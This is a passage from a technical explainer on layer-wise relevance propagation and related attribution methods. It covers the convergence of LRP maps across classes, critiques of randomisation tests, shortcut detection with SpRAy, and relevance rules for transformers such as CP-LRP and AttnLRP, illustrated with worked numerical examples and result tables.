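Take two neurons per layer and suppose that the shares are the same in every layer. Neuron 1 sends 0.8 of its relevance to neuron 1 below and 0.2 to neuron 2, while neuron 2 sends 0.4 and 0.6:

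| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 below | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| To neuron 2 below | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose class A starts with all its relevance at neuron 1 and class B with all of it at neuron 2. The difference between the two relevance distributions shrinks by 60% at each layer.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40 |
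| 2 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.688, 0.312 | 0.624, 0.376 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.670, 0.330 | 0.660, 0.340 | 0.010 |

Both classes approach two thirds and one third, and would do so from any other starting point.

The general proof treats the columns of the product as arrows. Because the entries are non-negative, all the arrows lie within one quarter of the plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the existing ones, which lies between them, so the widest angle between arrows can never grow. Sixt and colleagues show that this angle shrinks to zero if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two columns are at right angles when, for example, two neurons share no inputs. The product then has rank 1, which means all its columns point the same way.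 The choice of class can change the size or sign of the whole map but not its pattern, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in size.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers. To see how quickly the columns converge, Sixt and colleagues ran a simulation that multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because neurons at distant positions share no inputs, so the pattern at first becomes fixed only within each neighbourhood.

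They also measured convergence in trained networks by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 photos, most of the modified backward methods reached at least 0.99. Separately, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

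### Rules that escape

The proof assumes that no share is negative. If neuron 1 sends 1.5 and −0.5 instead, and neuron 2 sends −0.5 and 1.5, each still passes on a total of 1, but the difference between the classes doubles at every layer. Negative shares preserve the information about the class but can also amplify noise.

| Rule | Convergence in the tests by Sixt and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | None, like the gradient |
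| LRP-z+ | Among the fastest |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, despite some negative shares |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50, with noisy maps |
| LRP-0 in the dense layers, LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers | Begins at the convolutional layers |

The mixed recipe in the last row partly avoids the problem. On VGG-16, which has three dense layers at the top, the class can still determine which broad areas are bright, but the detail within them stays the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the whole map converges. Like LRP-0, LRP-ε with a small ε should avoid the problem. The theorem doesn't cover LRP-γ because LRP-γ keeps negative contributions, but a large γ should bring the problem back.

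DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with a reference, also did not converge. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as it propagates them back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT did converge.

Contrastive LRP does not fix the underlying problem, as they point out. In the small example, subtracting class B from class A after five layers leaves only 0.010 and −0.010. Rescaling makes that remainder as bright as any other map, so a viewer can't tell how little was left. The zebra photos show that the remainder can still help locate an object, but it is a poor guide to how much of the score came from that location.

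This result can be reconciled with the CLEVR-XAI tests, in which LRP-z+ was the best rule for finding the object that a question was about. A new question changes the neurons' outputs and therefore the matrices, while choosing another class for the same photo leaves every matrix below the output layer unchanged. LRP-z+ can therefore be good at showing what the network responded to even if it is bad at showing why the network preferred one answer.

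### Limits of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, defended the method in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first pointed out that two kinds of test give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and LRP change less than gradient maps when the weights are randomized, which counts against them. But the team also ran a test on three networks and 1,000 photos, replacing the 30 most relevant regions of each photo with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and LRP predicted the resulting fall in the network's output much better than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients.

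Part of their explanation concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps, which is about zero for unrelated noise. For two such maps with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the usual constants, the expected score is at most 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. A method that returned random dots without using the network would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Rank correlation has the same flaw, so noisy gradient maps do well on this test partly because they are noisy.

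The other part is that the randomised network keeps more of its old behaviour than one might expect. If the lower layers are intact and do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group's outputs are at least ten times as large as the other's, then when the strong group raises the neuron's sum, the chance that the weak group raises it more is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, randomising a single layer may barely affect the output. Binder and colleagues found that ResNet-34's class scores before and after such a change were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should hardly have changed either.

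They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank methods by how much their maps change. This is convincing, and it undermines any claim that the gradient is more faithful because its maps change more.

Binder and colleagues' argument does not explain the LRP-z+ results. Noise can explain why other methods scored as low as 0.4, but not why LRP-z+ maps for two different classes scored almost 1. Comparing maps for different classes or from random starting vectors leaves all the weights intact, so the argument about what survives randomisation doesn't apply to those tests. The maps also converge in VGG-16, which has no skip connections. Binder and colleagues do not discuss the convergence proof, and their blurring test used ordinary ImageNet photos, where finding the main object is usually enough. LRP-z+ maps can show where the strongest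 evidence lies and still contain very little information about which class it supports.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses randomisation more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 only as a complementary check, citing the criticisms by Binder and colleagues, and reported SSIM values of about 0.45 to 0.56. By Binder and colleagues' argument, such intermediate values could reflect either noise or a real dependence on the weights.

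*Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM for the same reason and used rank correlation without signs on 565 photos. After complete randomisation of VGG-16, LRP-ε maps still correlated at 0.34 with the originals, the highest of the methods compared. On ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.25 for both LRP-ε and LRP-γ. The LRP-ε result can't come from the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved, since this rule keeps its negative shares. A likelier cause is the multiplication by pixel values, which left the junco visible in 2018. Similarity after randomisation thus has at least two sources, and the remedy is a better reference point for the multiplication and negative relevance for the convergence.

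*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backward rules represent the input information a network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. That would explain why the maps locate objects well but separate classes poorly. This interpretation also gives up LRP's original claim that the map divides the score of a particular class among the inputs.

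*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists several ways to measure class dependence, such as comparing the maps for the most and least likely classes. It counts lower similarity as better and classifies the measure under plausibility, because different maps help people understand each class. Class dependence also matters for faithfulness, since a network can't score "zebra" above "elephant" without some difference in the evidence it uses for each. But lower similarity isn't always better, because two breeds of terrier may share most of their evidence, and accurate maps for them would then look alike.

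### Consequences for SR maps

The region detector receives only the heatmap, so if the LRP maps for "ox" and "gray wolf" have the same pattern, the SR maps will be the same. If the LRP maps differ slightly, the detector may remove that difference along with other faint variation.

Li and colleagues give the LRP-ε rule, whose maps are speckled but depend on the class. Switching to LRP-z+ would give the detector a cleaner heatmap but remove most of that dependence. An SR map for "gray wolf" could then highlight the ox, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had mistaken one animal for the other. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between VGG-16 and VGG-Face, because the two networks have different weights and therefore different matrices.

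A contrastive heatmap might give SR maps some class information without all the speckle, but the subtraction has to come before the detector. The detector discards the signs and scale of the relevances, so the difference between two finished SR maps doesn't measure a difference in evidence. This could be tested on the wolf photo by running SGLRP for "gray wolf", applying the detector, and painting over the marked region to see whether the score for "gray wolf" falls by more than the score for "ox".

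## 2016 to 2026: finding out whether the model itself uses context

Photos of sheep usually contain grass, and a network trained on them may use the grass to recognise the sheep. A bright area around the sheep in an SR map is no evidence of this, because the detector that filters the LRP heatmap always favours pixels near a bright spot over distant ones. The relevance that LRP assigns to the grass before filtering is better evidence. The best evidence comes from changing the grass and recording the effect on the score.

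### Blue sky and aeroplanes

An early example comes from the first LRP paper, where blue sky seemed to count toward "aeroplane" in a bag-of-words classifier. People at the PASCAL VOC workshops had already suspected this. Bach and colleagues printed maps for four photos, one with a less blue sky than the others, and reported the same pattern in photos they did not print.

This is only suggestive, since the four photos also show different aeroplanes. Turning the sky grey in a single photo would have isolated the sky's effect. Using the sky is not necessarily a fault, because most photographed aeroplanes are outdoors. The sky is therefore useful evidence except in unusual cases, such as an aeroplane in a hangar.

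An SR map would probably hide this dependence, because the detector darkens the interior of a large, evenly relevant area such as the sky, no matter how much that area contributes to the score.

### Relevance outside and inside the box

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, measured the use of context for whole classes of objects. They compared two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photos in which people had drawn a box around each object. One system was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, a refinement of the bag of words that records how the patches of an image differ from typical patches instead of only counting matches. They extended LRP to this second system and calculated an outside-inside relevance ratio:

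μ = (Σ R outside / number of pixels outside) / (Σ R inside / number of pixels inside)

A ratio of 1 means that pixels outside the boxes have as much relevance on average as pixels inside them. Suppose a box covers 2,000 of 10,000 pixels and has a total relevance of 4, while the other 8,000 pixels have a total of 1. The ratio is (1/8,000) / (4/2,000), or about 0.06. A fifth of the relevance lies outside the box, but the ratio is small because that relevance is averaged over so many pixels. The ratio is therefore better for comparing two classifiers on the same photos than for judging how much of a score came from context.

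The Fisher-vector system generally relied more on context than the deep network did. On photos of boats, for example, much of its relevance lay on the water. The measurement is somewhat imprecise because it uses bounding boxes. A box around an aeroplane flying diagonally also contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane.

The Fisher-vector system placed high relevance on a copyright tag in the corner of many horse photos. The tag was a good clue to the class and also appeared in the test photos, so the system recognised horses about as accurately as the deep network. The accuracy figures alone would not have exposed the problem. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

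An SR map would reveal the tag more easily than the sky, because the tag produces a small, dense cluster of relevance. The detector's bias toward the middle of the picture would dim this cluster, but it would still stand out if nothing else in the heatmap were as dense.

### Sorting many heatmaps at once

Someone who checks a few heatmaps can easily miss such a shortcut, because a horse photo without the tag may produce a perfectly sensible map. In 2019, Lapuschkin and other colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole collection into groups for a person to inspect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure as follows:

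1. Make a heatmap h for every image, and shrink the heatmaps if this helps.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair, s = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), but set it to zero unless one heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a table S and calculate L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the total similarity of each heatmap on its diagonal.
4. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one number per heatmap, so a few of them give every heatmap a short list of coordinates.
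5. Group heatmaps with similar coordinates, either with a clustering program or by eye on a two-dimensional plot.

The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two heatmaps σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two heatmaps 3σ apart have a similarity of 0.01. If the heatmaps form two groups with no similarity between them, L has two independent eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, and all the heatmaps in a group get the same coordinates. In practice, heatmaps in different groups are slightly similar, so the coordinates within a group are only roughly equal.

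Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps of the zeros form two clusters. In one, the network recognised the zero by its colour, and in the other by its shape.

### A test with few exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender then tested SpRAy under difficult conditions, using ResNet-18 networks trained on images in which a misleading clue nearly always accompanied the correct class. For every task except the follicle task, they built two versions that combined clue and class in different proportions.

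| Images | Task | Misleading clue | Usable SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
| Faces | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | One of two |
| Faces | Is the person blond? | Gender | Neither |
| Breast cancer tissue | Does it contain metastases? | Tint, which differs between two hospitals | One of two |
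| Ovarian follicles | Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | Yes |

Each version had 1,000 images, and its rarest combination of class and clue appeared in eight training images and two validation images. In the version of Squares where the background matched the class 98% of the time, the network correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images but 51.1% of a balanced test set, hardly better than guessing.

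SpRAy separated the bright and dark backgrounds almost perfectly but did much worse with the watermark. Of 30 faces that it labelled as not smiling with a bold watermark, only six had one. Delzer and Bender had expected better, since the original SpRAy work had used a watermark as its example. They suggest that the varying opacity and the tiny number of exceptions made the task harder.

For the blond faces, SpRAy often grouped the images by background colour instead of gender. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for other clues. But they also think the background colour happened to correlate with the class in their sample, in which case SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planted. They had no labels to check this with.

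The manual work is the larger difficulty for practical use. Clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and outlined the clusters by hand. They knew which clue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

They also found that easily interpreted heatmaps did not necessarily give good clusters, while some of the less attractive maps of Squares worked very well. Good clustering probably depended on the pattern being consistent within a group and different between groups. Replacing LRP maps with SR maps would make each picture easier to read, but might erase the difference SpRAy relies on, because an evenly relevant background is dark in an SR map whether its relevance is high or low.

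An SR map would also lose the signs of the relevance scores. In one photo of a face that was not smiling, LRP gave the mouth positive relevance for "not smiling" and a bold watermark negative relevance. An SR map could show both as bright, so a viewer couldn't tell that the watermark was pushing the network toward the wrong answer.

### Correcting the networks

Many methods for removing a shortcut require labels that show which images contain the misleading clue. One of them, RR-ClArC, uses these labels to find a direction in a layer's outputs that corresponds to the clue, then trains the network further with a penalty for responding to changes in that direction. Delzer and Bender ran it once with the true labels and once with the SpRAy labels.

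They also tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which needs no such labels. It generates altered images that change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original class.

The table shows the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and clue for the five cases with usable SpRAy labels. For Squares and the smiling faces, "matched" means the version in which the clue agreed with the class 98% of the time.

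| Images | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, matched | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, other version | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling faces, matched | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Breast cancer tissue | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC lost most of its benefit on the smiling faces and made the follicle network worse than before. Only these results matter for LRP, because the runs with true labels used no heatmaps. In the first row, though, accuracy rose by seven points even though the SpRAy labels were nearly identical to the true ones. Chance differences must therefore be large, probably because the researchers had to choose settings using only two validation images for each rare combination.

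CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine cases when the other methods had true labels. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. In practice, a human expert would have to judge large numbers of generated images.

### Using relevance to weight feature maps

Delzer and Bender got their SpRAy labels from relevance inside the network rather than at the pixels. Each filter of a convolutional layer forms a channel, and its grid of outputs is called a feature map. One channel might respond to fur and another to vertical edges.

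*Relevance-CAM* runs LRP-z+ back to a chosen layer and weights the feature map A_k of each channel k by the channel's total relevance:

map = Σ_k α_k · A_k, where α_k = Σ R_k(x, y)

The backward pass starts the same way as in contrastive LRP, which helps make the weights depend on the class. For a photo of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for the two classes marked different animals even in the first block of layers.

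The main test used 2,000 ImageNet photos, counting only those that the network had classified correctly. The researchers kept the half of each photo with the highest values in the map, masked the rest, and measured the percentage fall in the probability of the class, where a smaller fall is better. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the average fall was 21.5%, compared with 23.1% for Grad-CAM, which weights the channels by gradients. At a much earlier layer, the fall was 39.0%, compared with 74.9% for Grad-CAM. The difference was smaller in an early part of VGG-16, where the falls were 72.3% and 85.4%.

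This is good evidence that relevance is better than gradients for choosing channels in early layers, but weaker evidence about particular places in a photo. In a picture of a magpie on a rod, the maps from the last two blocks marked only the bird, while the map from the first block also clearly marked the rod. The paper's explanation is that ImageNet magpies often sit on branches, so the early layers treat the bird and the rod as one thing.

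The formula allows a simpler explanation. It multiplies each channel's output by a single number, the channel's total relevance, so a channel that matters because of the bird also highlights everything else it responds to. Suppose a channel's output is 2 at the bird and 1 at the rod, and its total relevance of 3 lies entirely on the bird because a later max-pooling layer discarded the response to the rod. The map still shows 6 at the bird and 3 at the rod.

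An SR map could do better here, because it starts from a heatmap that keeps the position of the relevance. A rod with no relevance would stay dark, except for any part right beside the bird. If the rod was bright in both kinds of map, it would be worth painting it out and running the network again.

### Following one channel at a time

Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in 2023 to show what different channels contribute to a heatmap. It works like ordinary LRP, except that at a chosen layer it passes relevance only through selected channels and sets the rest to zero. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image those channels used as evidence. A person can compare several such maps and may decide that one channel represents a mouth and another a watermark.

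The small two-input network shows why this can help. If its two hidden neurons play the part of channels, their LRP-0 messages form these conditional maps:

| Relevance passes through | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 only | 2 | 4 |
| h2 only | −2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

The conditional maps add up to the ordinary map, but they show separately the two effects of x1 that cancel in it. An SR map of the ordinary heatmap would not show either effect, because its detector receives only their sum.

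One could instead run the detector on each conditional heatmap, but if the software rescales every map to its own maximum, a channel with little relevance would look as important as one with a lot. In this network, h2's relevance of −1 could appear as bright as h1's relevance of 6.

CRP relies on the assumption that a channel stands for something a person can name. This seems more likely in deep layers, but a channel may respond to several unrelated things, and a clue may be spread over many channels. Delzer and Bender used CRP to make the heatmaps for SpRAy, but still could not separate the blond faces by gender, which involves many features, such as hairstyle, beard and make-up.

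### Head, body and background

CRP starts with a channel and finds the part of the photo its evidence came from. Gibaru and Nyiri proposed going the other way, from a region to the channels that carry its evidence. They multiply each neuron's relevance by the share of it that ends up in the region. If a neuron has a relevance of 3 and passes a third of it back to a dog's head, the head's evidence through that neuron is 1. They derive this from their entropy principle, but the calculation makes sense without it, provided the rule never produces negative shares.

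They applied the method to VGG-16 and 200 photos, 63 of cats and 137 of dogs. The photos came with outlines of the animals and boxes around their heads, so they could measure relevance on the head, the rest of the body and the background. The table shows medians for LRP-z+ and for the rule with Hebbian weights, which vary with each neuron's output.

| Region | Share of the photo | Share of the score, LRP-z+ | Share of the score, Hebbian weights |
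|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| Background | 49% | 18% | 23% |
| Biases | – | 17% | 9% |

With LRP-z+, the head received 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and more than the body in 198 of the 200 photos. With the Hebbian weights, the median ratio was 2.1. Half of the head's evidence under LRP-z+ passed through only 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The top ten channels for the head and the top ten for the body typically had only three in common.

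The experiment does not show that the face determines which breed VGG-16 chooses, though the network plausibly relies heavily on faces. The same work found that both rules give nearly the same map for the network's top two classes. Gibaru and Nyiri also say that the shares are not a causal test of the channels. Switching off the 24 channels, or covering the head and then an equal area of the body, would provide one. The sample also favours clearly visible animals, because the researchers left out photos in which the head or body was very small or the crop had cut off part of the head.

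The background figures are more direct evidence about context. Dividing the median shares by the median areas gives an outside-inside ratio of roughly 0.27 for LRP-z+, using the animal's outline instead of a box. Although this ratio is low, the background still receives 18% of the score, spread over half the photo. Some of that share may only reflect the rule, which gives relevance to every input that made a positive contribution, however slight. Replacing the backgrounds and measuring the change in score would show how much VGG-16 depends on them.

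Li and colleagues concluded from their SR maps that VGG-16 ignores context. The region experiment used different photos and another propagation rule, so it doesn't directly refute them, but it suggests how an SR map could make a model seem to ignore context. The detector would probably mark the dense relevance on the head and suppress the thin relevance behind the animal. A viewer would correctly see that the head was important, but could miss the relevance behind the animal, which made up nearly a fifth of the score.

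## 2021 to 2026: relevance propagation in transformers

The rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input times a fixed weight. Transformers, which are used in today's language models and many image classifiers, also compute some of their weights anew for every input. LRP had no good rule for such weights in 2015, and researchers still disagree about the best one.

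### Where the original rules fail

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and in a photo it is usually a square patch of, for example, 16 × 16 pixels. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In an attention layer, every token computes a query, a key and a value from its list. The layer compares one token's query q with the key k_i of each token i, turns the results into attention weights a_i, and uses these to average the values v_i:

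z_i = q·k_i / √d, a = softmax(z), o = Σ a_i·v_i

The z_i are the attention logits, d is the length of a key, and o is the output for the token the query came from.

The original rules have trouble with three of these operations. One is the multiplication of a_i by v_i, because the network computes both factors. Gradient × input assigns the whole product to each factor. If a_i = 0.75 and v_i = 4, each gets a relevance of 3, so a contribution of 3 becomes a total relevance of 6.

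The softmax is a problem because it responds only to differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 4 give the same weights as logits of 1 and 0. If every logit is zero, each of N tokens still gets a weight of 1/N, which no single logit accounts for.

Transformers also rescale each token's numbers to keep them in a steady range. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, while the simpler RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. For the numbers 1 and 7, the root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm outputs 0.2 and 1.4. If the score is the first output, gradient × input assigns 0.196 and −0.196 to the two inputs, which add up to zero. This happens for any numbers, because doubling them all leaves the outputs unchanged. A single normalisation layer can therefore reduce the total relevance to zero.

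### Combining relevance with attention gradients

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the importance of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. It avoided part of the problem by propagating relevance only as far back as the heads, not to the input.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, produced maps of the input. They used LRP to find the relevance R of every attention weight, multiplied it by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and kept only the positive products. For each block of layers they then calculated

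Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A × R)

and multiplied the matrices Ā of all the blocks together. The identity matrix I stands for the skip connection, through which a token also passes on its own list unchanged. An entry in the final matrix shows how strongly one token influenced another, and the row for the token that the classifier reads gives the map.

The gradient makes the map depend on the class, unlike a map made from attention weights alone. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that the method outperformed attention-only baselines. But the map no longer divides the score among the inputs. It also cannot show evidence against a class, and for photos it has only one value per patch.

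It is also unclear how much LRP contributed. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chefer and colleagues later found that using only the gradients, without the relevance, made the method more faithful in cross-attention layers, where tokens from one input attend to those from another.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, returned to dividing the score. Their method, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as if they were fixed, so that the values receive all the relevance:

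R(v_i) = Σ (a_i·v_i / o) · R(o)

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so the query, the key and the softmax receive no relevance. Each value receives the sum of its relevance from all the outputs to which it contributed. CP-LRP also treats the denominator of a normalisation layer as a constant, which makes the division an ordinary scaling, so each number has the same relevance before and after it is rescaled.

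With CP-LRP, the relevances in the RMSNorm example become 0.2 and 0, which add up to the score. But the relevance of 0 does not reflect the second number's influence. Setting the 7 to zero would raise the first output from 0.2 to 1.41, so the 7 lowers the score.

CP-LRP is easy to run because a programmer can have the software treat these quantities as constants and then calculate gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the step through the activation functions of the dense layers between them, so results labelled "LRP" for transformers do not always come from the same calculation.

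### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues objected that CP-LRP ignores how the network chose where to attend. Their method, AttnLRP, has a rule for each of the three operations:

- **Products:** each of N factors gets 1/N of the product's relevance, so an attention weight and a value get half each. The same rule divides a logit's relevance between the query and the key.
- **Softmax:** R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i · Σ R(a))
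- **Normalisation:** each number keeps its relevance, as in CP-LRP.

Achtibat and colleagues derived the softmax rule from a Taylor expansion at the actual logits. The rule does not conserve relevance, which they consider correct because softmax returns 1/N even when all logits are zero. They argue that it therefore contains something like a bias, which should absorb some of the relevance. For normalisation, Ali and colleagues had introduced treating the denominator as a constant as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues showed that this follows from a Taylor expansion around zero.

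An attention head attending to two tokens shows the difference. Suppose the query is 1.1, the keys are 1 and 0, and the values are 4 and 8. The logits are 1.1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·8 = 5. If the output has a relevance of 5, CP-LRP gives 3 to the first value and 2 to the second.

AttnLRP gives half of these amounts, 1.5 and 1, to the values and the other half to the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first logit 1.1·(1.5 − 0.75·2.5), or about −0.4, and the second logit 0. The first logit's relevance is negative because the first token's value of 4 is below the average of 5, so attending to it more would lower the output. The query and the first key get −0.2 each.

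| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token that sent the query | Absorbed by the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.3 | 1 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Fall in output when masked | −3 | 1 | – | – |

Masking a token removes it from the average, and the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens. Masking token 1 raises the output to 8, so the token's effect is −3, yet both methods give it the most relevance. The CP-LRP figures exactly match the effect of setting a token's value to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed, which lowers the output by 3 for token 1 and by 2 for token 2.

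The softmax rule also uses zero as an implicit baseline, as gradient × input does. Adding 1 to both logits changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the logits' relevances from −0.4 and 0 to −0.8 and 0.4.

### The 2024 tests

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with the same kind of two-way perturbation test that Gibaru and Nyiri later used on VGG-16. Higher scores in the table are better. The image transformer ViT-B-16 classified photos, and the language model LLaMA 2-7B classified film reviews and predicted the next word of encyclopedia articles.

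| Method | Photos | Film reviews | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weighted by gradients, without LRP | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first on all three tasks, and the usual gradient methods were far behind. On photos, most of its lead over CP-LRP came from using LRP-γ in the linear layers of the image network. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's new softmax and product rules for attention added only another 0.13. Those rules mattered more for text, where neither method used LRP-γ.

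They mattered most in Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes each token through a few of its sub-networks, which adds softmax and multiplication steps. When it answered questions about a passage, the most relevant token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP, compared with 50% with CP-LRP and 56% with gradient × input. In Flan-T5-XL, a language model with standard attention layers, the figures were 94%, 91% and 60%. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a test of plausibility because a model may also need words outside the answer to find it.

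They also used relevance to choose which neurons to change. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". AttnLRP ranked one neuron in layer 17 as highly relevant, and that neuron also responded to other texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron connected with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons can steer the output. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result is weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on the "cold" neuron.

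### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's embedding, while many recent language models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier methods gave positions no relevance of their own.

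For added positions, their rule is ordinary LRP-ε applied to the sum:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

For positions encoded as rotations, they average the relevance of the rotated query and key in every layer and assign the result to the position. To get one number per token, they add up the positive relevances of the token and its positions in all layers. Because they leave out the negative relevances, the final map no longer adds up to the score, although the propagation rules are designed to conserve relevance.

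The gains over AttnLRP in text were mostly modest. In one test, LLaMA 2-7B received the words of a film review in order of relevance. The area under the curve, where higher is better, rose from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. Surprisingly, a map of positional relevance alone reached 0.771. Positions evidently carry information about which tokens matter, but much of it seems to overlap with what AttnLRP already finds.

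In tests on image transformers, Bakish and colleagues' method preserved the networks' accuracy better than AttnLRP at all three network sizes when they removed the least relevant patches first. When they removed the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. The two maps may have different strengths, since AttnLRP tends to pick out a few decisive patches, whereas positional relevance spreads over the whole object.

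That spread resembles what an SR map is supposed to provide, but it comes from the network's own calculation. It also improved the overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, a measure of plausibility, from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest network and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. Bakish and colleagues also expect positional relevance to be higher for objects with a typical setting, such as boats on water, but they did not test this.

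### The order of multiplication

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a flaw in AttnLRP's product rule. It violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. Their proof needs only the product of three numbers, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

| Order of calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
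|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product 2 × 3, then splits the product's share between the 2 and the 3. In the second row, the 2 gets the larger share. Setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by the full 24, so the function itself provides no basis for giving more to the 2 or the 4. If the software treated the multiplication as one step, AttnLRP's general rule for N factors would give each number 8, which differs from both rows.

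To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention networks with the same weights and no softmax. One calculated (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. Both recognised about 85% of handwritten digits, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax in an ordinary transformer fixes the order of these two multiplications, so this ambiguity does not arise there. Still, the example shows that the equal split is a convention that the function itself does not determine.

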